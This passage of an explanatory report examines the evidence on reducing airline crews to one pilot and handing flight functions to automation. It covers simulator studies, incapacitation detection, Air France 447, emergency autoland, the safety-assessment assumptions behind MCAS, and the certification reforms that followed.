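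Median mental demand was 7.9 in this period and 6.8 once both pilots were on duty. For the medical emergency, the medians were 3.0 and 4.0. Individual ratings of the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10, so the same failures overloaded some pilots and hardly troubled others. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. All nine pilots still shut down the correct hydraulic pumps with nobody to check them.

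The pilots attributed much of this to the aircraft. The autopilot kept working, and the screens listed each failure and what to do about it. Several said an older Airbus would have been much harder to manage alone. The result therefore applies to failures an A350 can diagnose, and the pilots suggested that a vaguer fault would be a better test.

### Decisions made alone

In eight of the 18 flights, the flying pilot chose an airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crew later changed that choice in four of them. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He found the mistake when he explained his plan to the captain, and the crew went to Faro instead.

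Niedermeier and Buch treat this as evidence for the value of a second pilot, and it is a good illustration. But in another crew, the returning captain missed a notice about the airport and was the one who first chose Lisbon. The researchers did not run either scenario with two pilots on duty from the start, so nobody knows how often ordinary crews would make the same mistake.

A second opinion can also make a decision worse. In the hydraulic scenario, three crews calculated their landing distance without the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway, even though the reversers still worked. The calculated distance was more than 3,400 metres, which ruled out every nearby airport and left London. Two flying pilots had picked closer airports before their crews settled on London. The longer runway gave more margin for stopping, but reaching it would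 take about an extra hour in an aircraft that had lost two hydraulic systems. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had left out the reversers deliberately.

Captains often broke the 15-minute rule, taking an active part too early in five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic ones. They were responsible for the aircraft and found it artificial to sit and watch. Some pilots proposed letting the person who has just woken decide when they are fit, but people judge their own sleep inertia poorly. These captains had not slept, so their impatience is weak evidence of how quickly a sleeper would recover.

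Waiting for the captain can also take the flight away from good airports. One flying pilot continued towards Iceland, further from the airports in Britain, so that the captain could take part in the decision. A procedure that forbids the captain to decide for 15 minutes has to give the junior pilot clear authority to decide alone. Otherwise, each pilot may wait for the other while the flight passes good airports. Niedermeier and Buch recommend agreeing on diversion airports before the captain goes to rest, which would help.

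The experiment also asked how well each pilot understood the situation. In the hydraulic scenario, the returning captains had a median awareness score of 46.9 while they were still only allowed to watch, against 32.8 for the pilots who had been there all along. The questionnaire combines a person's own ratings in the formula

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply),

where demand is how complex and changeable the situation seems, and supply is how much attention the person has for it. A captain who is only watching may find the situation less demanding, and so score higher without knowing more. Most captains did say that the system displays helped them catch up quickly. The scores do not show whether they were right about what had happened, because nobody tested them on the facts.

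The simulator could not reproduce the social pressure against waking a captain. Several first officers said they would hesitate to wake the captain for what might prove a minor problem. The pressure would grow if airlines used the rest periods to schedule longer flights. Waking the captain, even as a precaution, might then leave the crew without enough rest to reach the destination and force a diversion.

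### When the lone pilot falls ill

A pilot who falls asleep or becomes ill may be unable to call anyone. Sudden, complete incapacitation is rare, but milder forms appear to be much more common. Roelen, Simons and colleagues' *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (2024) includes the project's survey of pilots. About 6,300 people responded, and 4,161 gave information about incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, someone who flies 750 hours a year would notice one or two cases a year.

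The figure could be too high or too low. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness, which was the most frequently mentioned problem. Pilots joined through open invitations, such as one that Franklin posted in an online forum at EASA, so those who had experienced a case may have been more likely to answer. However, the figure leaves out any cases that pilots failed to notice.

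Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite FAA figures for 1980 to 1989 that suggest how much a second pilot can matter. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed the aircraft safely each time. The comparison is inexact because the figures come from accident records, which may omit lone pilots who recovered in time. But the difference is so large that the second pilot probably accounts for much of it.

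In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that the colleague in the next seat was subtly incapacitated, with an average of a minute and a half. Zon and Roelen use that average as the standard for anything that replaces the second pilot in detecting incapacitation.

Cabin crew visits would not meet it. If someone looks in every 15 minutes and a pilot passes out at a random moment, the average wait is seven and a half minutes. The resting pilot then has to wake up and recover, so with the 15-minute recovery period from the A350 experiment, the aircraft would fly for more than 20 minutes on average without a fully fit pilot. The autopilot could probably handle that on a quiet stretch of cruise, but perhaps not during a storm or after a failure. A visitor may also fail to notice that a pilot who answers routine questions normally can no longer think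 clearly.

Cameras can measure how long a person's eyes stay closed, a useful sign of drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may make this measurement unreliable. Sensors for heart or brain activity provide more information, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Software could detect strange control inputs, but in cruise there may be no inputs for long periods. A device that requires the pilot to press a button at intervals, as train drivers do, would detect a pilot who has passed out, but it could interrupt other work and would not necessarily detect confusion.

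The project found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A human colleague can notice sweating or an odd remark and ask the other pilot how they feel. A combination of devices might work better than any single device, but someone would have to show that it detects enough cases without waking the resting pilot for false alarms.

### What "not demonstrated" means

Zon and Roelen conclude that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this conclusion but noted that the research used current cockpit designs as its reference. It named five problems: detecting incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checking, and physical needs such as toilet breaks.

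Failing to show that two things are equally safe does not prove that one is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use, so Zon and Roelen could not judge, for example, how well those systems would support handovers or detect a sick pilot. A better cockpit might close some of the gaps, but the project could not test this without those details.

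The strength of the evidence also varies by problem. The case on incapacitation is fairly strong, because the researchers reviewed the available detection methods and found them slower or less accurate than a colleague. The case on cross-checking is mainly an argument that software cannot yet check every kind of decision, supported by a few simulator examples. On sleep inertia, the project's own experiment found no loss of speed but was too small to be conclusive. For now, the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove a pilot, so each of these uncertainties counts against doing so.

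Manufacturers argue that the automation on modern airliners, together with new equipment, procedures and training, can make long periods with one pilot safe. In a 2022 presentation that Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise, Airbus said its design should manage incapacitation and drowsiness, reduce workload, help with failures, limit errors and allow a safe toilet break. These aims cover most of the problems that the project later identified, but Airbus did not explain to the researchers how its design would achieve them.

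Pilot unions saw the result as support for their opposition. In a statement that appears in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations called it "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns and warned against compromising safety "for commercial convenience". The federation also accepted that the study was "not a final verdict". Unions have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, and manufacturers have one in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, but these interests don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

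According to Ferraiuolo's *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (2025), the project consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, along with associations of pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers. The subject was so sensitive that the project avoided public conferences and dropped its plans for social media.

The commercial case depends on whether regulators will let airlines schedule longer duties for two-pilot crews, which they have not decided. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crews can take turns to rest, and Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless the rules changed. If the rules did change, the lone pilot would face the same pressure not to wake a colleague that the first officers described.

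EASA now plans to introduce new cockpit technology on flights with two working pilots and to consider smaller crews only if the technology proves useful there. This is a cautious way to test a drowsiness detector, because a second pilot is present if it fails. These flights will reveal less about how pilots behave when they are alone.

Regulators already allow one pilot to fly some small jets, including the HondaJet and several Cessna Citations, if the aircraft carries particular equipment, such as a working autopilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reject these aircraft as a model for airliners, because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, which put fewer people at risk. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly certain other Citations that normally require two. Models such as the Citation 525 are approved for a single pilot and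 don't need such an exemption.

### One supervisor for several aircraft

A ground operator could take over some of the second pilot's work. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck see no benefit in giving each flight its own operator throughout, because the airline would still employ two people per aircraft, and they would have to work together over a radio link. The airline would save on staff if one operator looked after several flights and gave each one full attention only when it needed help.

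A remote operator can check a decision or suggest an airport, provided the link works and nobody has tampered with it, but cannot see smoke in the cockpit or put out a fire. Like a lone pilot, the operator may have to respond to a sudden emergency after a long quiet period, having hardly thought about the aircraft involved. Shift changes also need planning. In one proposal, the new operator watches the traffic for the last five or ten minutes of the old operator's shift.

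Companies that want no pilot on board depend on this arrangement even more. Oregon State University has evaluated pilots who supervise delivery drones for Wing, a sister company of Google. In 2026, NASA and air taxi developer Wisk simulated one person supervising three aircraft. The risks differ because a drone in trouble can usually abandon its delivery, while an air taxi must land its passengers safely.

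An average workload rating would reveal little about the safety of either arrangement, because the danger lies in the moments when two aircraft need help together. Suppose that each aircraft needs the supervisor for a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others. With three aircraft, the chance that at least two need help at a given moment is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is 5 per cent, or three minutes in every hour, the supervisor of three aircraft has about nine minutes of work an hour and would probably report a low workload. Two or more aircraft need help at the same time for about 26 seconds an hour. With ten aircraft, a little over three times as many, this overlap is about twelve times as long, at about five minutes an hour.

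These figures are invented, and they are optimistic because they assume that problems on different aircraft occur independently. A thunderstorm over a landing site affects every aircraft heading there, and a failed radio mast can cut off a whole fleet. The supervisor then has three urgent problems at once after an hour with almost none. While the supervisor deals with one aircraft, the other two must stay safe on their own and have enough battery charge to wait.

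## Flight tests and records of real operations

Records from real flights show which unplanned problems pilots meet and how they respond, whereas in a simulator researchers decide what fails and when. But researchers can't repeat a real flight to see what would have happened without the pilot.

### The source of the 55 per cent figure

According to figures cited by Neogi and colleagues, 55 per cent of major incidents involved an equipment malfunction, and in more than 45 per cent of those incidents there was no procedure for the malfunction. The figures come from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers that reviewed how crews use cockpit automation.

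The panel defined a major incident as an event short of an accident that an official board had investigated. The panel reviewed only 20 such incidents, all after 1996 and involving the systems that manage an airliner's flight path. Each incident is therefore 5 per cent of the total, and 55 per cent is 11 incidents.

Neogi and colleagues read the second figure as a share of the incidents with a malfunction, which would make it five of the 11. But the panel seems to have calculated its percentages over all the incidents it reviewed, which would make it nine of the 20. These fractions, 45.5 and 45 per cent, are too close to distinguish clearly between the readings using the figure alone. On either reading, it describes fewer than ten flights.

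The sample also favours unusual failures. The panel noted that boards had opened many of these investigations because something had failed unexpectedly, so a malfunction with no checklist made an incident more likely to be included. The figures cannot show how often pilots face such a malfunction, only that some crews have coped with one.

The panel cites the case of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that was flying north-west of Perth in 2005 when a software error let its computers use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The flight computer and the autopilot both used the false data, and the aircraft left its intended flight path. The manuals had no specific instructions for this situation, so the crew had to work out that the automation was using bad data. They landed safely.

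### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

Airlines also invite trained observers into the cockpit on normal flights to record what the crew has to deal with. The working group obtained summaries of 9,155 such flights worldwide. Malfunctions were a threat on 20 per cent of them and bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Only about one flight in ten went as the crew had first entered it into the flight management computer.

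Investigators identified a malfunction as a factor in four of the 26 accidents that the panel reviewed (15 per cent). Malfunctions were no more common in these accidents than on ordinary flights, which suggests that crews cope with most of them. The comparison is rough, because the sample is small and investigators looking for causes probably apply a stricter test than observers noting complications.

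The 20 per cent figure is still cited. Pritchett gave a similar one to the 2026 conference, and Butler, in *Embry-Riddle President Puts Forward New Approach to Resilient Performance in Aviation Safety*, writes that pilots "intervene to manage aircraft malfunctions" on a fifth of normal flights. The observers' category was broader. They counted as a threat anything that could complicate the flight and might reduce its safety margin, which could include a fault the crew only had to note and work around. The figure therefore measures how often a malfunction gives crews extra work, and is weak evidence of how often they prevent an accident.

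This matters for a more striking number. Holbrook (2024), in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*, estimates that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. One can get a ratio of that size by assuming that crews intervene on 20 per cent of flights, that 1.6 flights in a million end in an accident, and that pilot error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents:

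0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.0000016) ≈ 156,000.

If the estimate uses assumptions like these, it counts every malfunction a crew handled as a threat to the flight's safety, though many of those flights would probably have landed safely with a less capable crew or no crew.

Voluntary reports add the pilots' own explanations, which observers and flight recorders can miss. The panel studied 734 reports that pilots and controllers sent to a confidential US reporting system, mostly between 2002 and 2007. About 60 per cent described an error in using the flight management computer, and 38 per cent described automation that did something unexpected.

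People choose what to report, so these percentages are not rates either. Almost 60 per cent of the reports involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route, and they peaked around the time that Atlanta and Dallas introduced new computer-flown departure routes. The reports gave good warning about those routes but do not represent flying in general. Airlines run similar programmes. Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, reports that NASA researchers found support in them for the pilot's role, but no data on how often pilots prevent accidents.

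Some pilot interventions are never reported. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, looked for them in routine flight recordings, using software that estimated the risk that an aircraft would be too fast at 1,000 feet. On some flights, the risk rose and then fell after the pilot selected a different speed or slowed the descent. Nobody would normally have examined those flights, because nothing went wrong. Researchers still have to ask pilots why they acted, because the recordings show only what they did.

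Intervening can also create problems. In the cockpit observations, crews broke off only 3 per cent of the approaches on which the aircraft had not settled at a suitable speed and rate of descent. In 98 per cent of those go-arounds, the aircraft exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Most of the crews who carried on landed within all limits. Crews therefore handle a go-around less precisely than a routine landing, as the 747 pilots did in the simulator. Carrying on is not necessarily safer, because the few approaches that end badly may end catastrophically.

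### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots were at the controls, and the less experienced one was flying. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the official findings quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The report itself, by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, gives this sequence:

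| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight control system switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. The pilot flying took over and raised the nose. |
| 0:11 | The other pilot said that they had lost the speeds. The nose kept rising, to 11 degrees. |
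| 0:31 | The left display was correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft had climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. |
| 0:46 | A continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying applied full thrust and again raised the nose. |
| 1:32 | The other pilot took control. The pilot flying took it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 1:37 | The captain returned. Seconds later the stall warning stopped, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
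| About 2:12 | The pilot flying lowered the nose, and the stall warning sounded again. |
| 4:23 | The recording ended as the aircraft hit the ocean. |

At first only the airspeed readings were wrong, and the crew detected the problem within 11 seconds. All three speed displays agreed again after about a minute, but by then the pilots' own inputs had caused a much worse problem, a stall, which they never seem to have diagnosed. When Casner and colleagues gave 747 pilots false airspeed readings, those pilots also found it harder to diagnose the problem than to detect it.

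The warning system made that problem harder to understand. The alarm depended on valid speed readings, and the aircraft was flying so slowly, at such a steep angle to the airflow, that the system rejected the readings and the alarm stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the first step in recovering from a stall, the readings became valid and the alarm came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The BEA also cites research showing that busy people may fail to register a rare alarm, especially if it conflicts with what they see.

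The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which begins with memorized nose angles and thrust settings that keep the aircraft safe while pilots look up more exact ones. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that neither co-pilot called for the procedure, and that they had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed. However, the BEA's training records list a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed for each of them in the previous six months, so the main gap may have been practice at cruising altitude. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in those six months, but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings.

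The BEA compared the accident with 17 other events in similar conditions. Those crews also rarely called for the procedure. They found the situation hard to analyse, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with it. Yet they survived and could describe what had happened. Some had first concentrated on nose angle and thrust, roughly as the procedure requires. The accident is therefore weak evidence that pilots cannot cope with losing their airspeed readings. Together with the 17 other events, it is much stronger evidence that pilots do not cope in the way the procedure's designers expected, which was to recognise the fault and recall the right steps by reflex.

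The accident also does not show that a third pilot on call is enough. The captain was back 52 seconds after his colleague first called him, much faster than anyone plans for in extended minimum-crew operations. By then the aircraft was already falling, its displays and alarms contradicted each other, and he had less than three minutes to make sense of them.

A different division of work might have helped. For the first minute, the crew's job was to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust, which automation can do without airspeed data. The autopilot handed control to the pilots when their information was worst. An autopilot that held the aircraft steady and alerted the pilots to the disagreement would have given them time to diagnose it. However, designers would have to show that it could detect when holding steady was safe.

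### Ground-collision avoidance

Automation can also take over from the pilot. The US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It then returns control to the pilot, who can override the system at any time.

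In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft dived towards the ground at supersonic speed. The instructor, flying another F-16, told the student to recover. The aircraft's automation pulled it out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness.

The system's developers had credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft by the time they received the Collier Trophy, a US aviation award, in 2019. These cases are more convincing than most records of rescues because it is fairly clear what would have happened otherwise. An unconscious pilot could not have pulled up, and even a conscious one would have had little chance, since the system waits until almost the last moment to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying. But the count leaves out unwanted activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it is not enough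 to calculate a success rate.

This division of work resembles the one Fitts and colleagues recommended in 1951, in which machines monitor people. The pilot flies and makes the decisions, while the machine monitors for one danger, hitting the ground, and has one response to it. Nobody has to watch for a rare failure of the automation during normal flight, because the pilot is already responsible for avoiding the ground.

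This system would be hard to copy directly in an air taxi, which deliberately approaches the ground at the end of every flight and may have buildings on both sides. A fighter usually has empty sky above it, so pulling up is nearly always safe. An air taxi's system would need to distinguish a bad approach from a normal one, and might have to choose among several escape routes.

### The first emergency autoland

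Emergency autoland takes over for much longer. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a maintenance company had added Garmin's system ten months before the emergency, according to King Air Magazine.

The King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Garmin Autoland activated automatically. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the two pilots were conscious but chose to monitor the system instead of switching it off because the flying conditions were complex. Autoland landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, a little over 30 minutes after take-off. The aircraft had lost contact with air traffic control, according to an FAA statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself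 safely with Autoland system* (2025).

An early Denver7 report, *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, said that the pilot had been incapacitated. But the operator then confirmed that both pilots had remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). The operator also praised the pilots' "exceptional judgment" in a statement quoted in Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025).

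The flight shows that the system could fly a real aircraft with a real fault down to a runway, outside a test programme. It would have been recorded as a rescue under the first account, but after the correction it is not evidence that the system saved anyone, because two capable pilots might well have landed safely themselves.

The autoland system is meant for people who cannot fly, but these two professional pilots used it to help with a heavy workload. They kept the option of taking over while it selected the airport and flew the approach, which made them its supervisors. Their decision may have been the safest one available. If other crews start to do the same, designers will have to consider what those crews need to see on the displays, as well as what a frightened passenger needs.

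### A safety pilot's hand on the switch

Flight tests can record interventions more closely, because engineers know when the pilot takes over and what the automation was doing. An optionally piloted aircraft is useful for this, since it can fly with or without someone on board. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes about 200 hours of tests in Canada between 2021 and 2023. The company Ribbit had fitted a small two-seat aeroplane with automation that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. On some flights a safety pilot on board had a switch to disengage the automation, and on others a pilot supervised from the ground.

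Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data, and rated their trust in the automation from 0 to 1 at each moment. They also estimated a threshold, which is the trust they needed in order to let the automation continue. In this model, the pilot takes over when

trust < threshold.

Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.7 throughout a flight. If the threshold is 0.2 while taxiing, the pilot leaves the automation alone. If it rises to 0.8 in a gusty landing, the pilot takes over, even though the automation is performing as well as before. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Wang and colleagues report:

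| Phase | Threshold | What the pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Sometimes took over because the automation accelerated and braked too gently for them |
| Take-off | Rising | Kept a hand over the disengage switch, and grew tense if the nose dipped after lift-off, even when this was safe |
| Cruise | Fairly steady | Relaxed, and trusted the automation more as the flight went on |
| Landing | Highest | Watched for small errors, with a hand ready to take over |

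In cruise, the automation always flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilots, but the pilots did not judge it by performance alone. Some tests required the aircraft to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. In these tests, the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they made them by hand than when the automation did, although they knew the automation had finer control.

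The taxi results show that counts of interventions can mislead, because a pilot may take over out of impatience when the automation has not failed and the aircraft does not need rescuing. Engineers would underrate the automation if they counted every takeover as a failure, and overrate the pilot if they counted every one as a rescue.

The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the flight recordings because the participants inferred trust after the flights, from the videos and data. They relied partly on when the pilot had disengaged the automation, and a rating based on a takeover cannot explain that takeover. Most of the researchers worked for the company that built the system, and they do not report how many interventions occurred or how many were necessary. The study is a good source of ideas about why pilots take over, but it cannot show whether taking over made the flights safer.

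### What accident files leave out

Accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80 per cent of cases. Holbrook and colleagues report that people have used this figure to argue for removing pilots. In its plans for air taxis, for example, Uber identified pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

Holbrook and colleagues compare this reasoning to a mistake from the Second World War. Analysts mapped the bullet holes in bombers that came home and at first wanted to put armour where the holes were. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the bombers hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour belonged where the survivors had no holes. Accident files have the opposite gap, because they contain the flights that pilots failed to save and leave out most of those they saved.

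An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two airline industries each operate 10 million flights. An emergency here is a situation that will end in an accident unless someone or something resolves it.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 10,000 | 100 |
| Emergencies that pilots resolve | 9,990 | 90 |
| Accidents after pilots fail to resolve an emergency | 10 | 10 |
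| Accidents that pilots cause on otherwise normal flights | 6 | 6 |
| Accidents from other causes | 4 | 4 |
| Share of accidents blamed on pilots | 80% | 80% |
| Accidents if a machine that resolves 99% of emergencies replaces the pilots | 104 | 5 |

Both industries have the same record of 20 accidents, 16 of them blamed on pilots. In Industry A, replacing the pilots with the machine raises accidents from 20 to 104, because the machine fails in 100 emergencies. In Industry B, the same machine fails in only one emergency, and accidents fall from 20 to five. The example favours the machine by assuming that it never causes an accident on a normal flight.

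The files also cannot show how good the machine would have to be. To match the pilots' total of 20 accidents, it could fail in at most 16 emergencies, so it would have to resolve 99.84 per cent of emergencies in Industry A but only 84 per cent in Industry B.

Collections of successful rescues, such as the 20 major incidents, have the reverse bias. Counting every malfunction on an ordinary flight as an emergency would also be misleading, because most malfunctions would never have led to an accident. If malfunctions occurred on 20 per cent of flights, each of these industries would have two million emergencies by that count. To find out which industry real aviation resembles more, researchers would need to estimate how many of those two million flights would have crashed if nobody on board had dealt with the fault.

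## What regulators require before a function moves to the machine

Regulators must decide whether a design is safe before it has an accident record, so they ask the manufacturer to predict what could fail, how the crew would respond and how much harm would follow. If the manufacturer relies on the pilot to limit the harm, the pilot becomes part of the safety case, the evidence that the aircraft is safe enough to approve.

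### From a failure to an allowed rate

Manufacturers make these predictions in a functional hazard assessment, which they begin early in the design. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on the method for large aeroplanes. Suppose an airliner has a motor that trims the aircraft by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. For one possible failure, the analysts might reason as follows:

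1. The failure is that the motor runs by itself and pushes the nose down.
2. The expected response is that the pilot pulls back, switches off the motor and trims by hand.
3. With that response, the crew has much more work but keeps control, so the severity is "major".
4. A major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours at most.

| Severity | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the crew | Effect on passengers | Highest allowed rate, per flight hour |
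|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Significantly more work, or discomfort | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | Too much work or distress to be relied on | Serious or fatal injuries to a few | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacitation | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

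Regulators also require that no single fault cause a catastrophic failure. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure of one in a billion comes from the aim that all of an aircraft's systems together cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

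A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have a particular major failure up to 30 times a year and a particular catastrophic failure about once in 330 years.

In the trim example, the rating depends on the second step. If the pilot does not respond, the aircraft dives into the ground, which is catastrophic. Relying on the pilot therefore allows the motor to fail 10,000 times as often. If the motor fails at a rate *f* and pilots lose control in a fraction *q* of those failures, then

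accident rate = *f* × *q*.

If *f* is one in 100,000 hours, *q* must be at most one in 10,000 to keep accidents below one in a billion hours.

Manufacturers do not have to show that pilots are this reliable. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to calculate the probability of crew errors, so it asks manufacturers to verify that the crew will get a warning, will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. Specialists judge this, with simulator or flight tests if the situation is complex. If they find the warning recognisable and the workload acceptable, the analysis may treat the response as successful, which in effect sets *q* to zero. This assumption looks optimistic for confusing faults. When Casner and colleagues gave 16 Boeing 747 pilots false airspeed readings, 15 came close to a stall.

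The FAA limits how far a manufacturer can rely on the crew. Crew action can reduce the effects of a failure but should not replace sound design, and analysts have to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. Any warning must come early enough for the crew to prevent a catastrophe.

The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) introduced a separate rule for the equipment that crews use, to reduce crew errors and help crews detect and manage the ones they make. It requires equipment to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. An autopilot with an off switch easily meets this requirement, but a pilot who switched off the computer that stabilises an eVTOL aircraft would lose control.

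### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when the expected response is wrong. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by trimming the nose down. A high reading from just one of the two sensors that measure this angle could trigger it. The pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later.

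The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, describes how Boeing assessed the risk. Boeing considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and rated this as "major" in normal flight. It assumed that pilots would:

- readily recognise the problem from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls;
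- counter it with ordinary control movements, without exceptional skill or strength;
- trim away the extra force on the controls immediately;
- follow the memorised procedure for runaway trim if the problem continued.

The problem extended beyond one aircraft, because Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models and those assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

The assumption about timing seems to have come from test flying. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) summarises the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined how the FAA approved the aircraft. FAA guidance told test pilots to delay their response to a fault by at least one second for recognition and one to three seconds for reaction. Manufacturers appeared to treat this as evidence that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds.

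But a test pilot knows which fault is coming. The panel found no studies supporting the FAA's figures. It cited FAA experiments in which pilots of small aircraft took many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions.

### What the crews faced

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. On the real flights, the sensor fault also triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed, and it set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. The stick shaker started around take-off, before MCAS first activated.

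| Flight | Error in the sensor reading | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20 degrees | Countered several nose-down inputs, then switched off the trim motor. The captain switched it on again, the problem returned, and he switched it off for good. | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20 degrees | Countered more than 20 inputs, but not the last few fully | Crashed, killing 189 |
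| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59 degrees | Countered the first input partly and the second fully, then switched off the motor with the aircraft still out of trim. They apparently switched it on again shortly before the end, and MCAS acted once more. | Crashed, killing 157 |

The Ethiopian captain began trimming against MCAS about 12 seconds after its first input began, though he may have pulled on the controls sooner. His crew later used the switches the procedure called for but still had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level.

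The first Lion Air crew showed that pilots could overcome the fault, but they worked out what the trim was doing only after several inputs, so their flight does not support the assumption that pilots recognize the fault immediately. Three flights are too few to give a success rate, but two failures in three are hard to reconcile with the failure rate of one in 10,000 required in the trim example.

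The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in a statement that neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected. The agency did not analyse the pilots' actions, so its report does not establish how much training or individual decisions contributed.

It made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing and other manufacturers of US-approved airliners should repeat any assessment that assumed the crew would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering every alert the crew might get. The FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop methods for checking assumed responses, and write those methods into its rules. It should also set standards for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action, and then require such displays.

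### What has changed since

Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which GAMA quotes. The Act prohibits the FAA from approving a new or modified airliner design with 30 or more seats unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilots' response times, based on tests, analysis or other technical validation. The prohibition takes effect only after the FAA has issued rules following an expert review. The Act also requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their operational evaluations.

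Other provisions deal with designs that change during development, as MCAS did. Boeing extended it to lower speeds, and pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after a 2016 revision, but the severity rating stayed the same. The FAA's *N 8110.120* describes interim policies under which manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and the FAA checks at set milestones whether changes have made a system new or unusual. Such a check would have given the FAA another chance to question MCAS.

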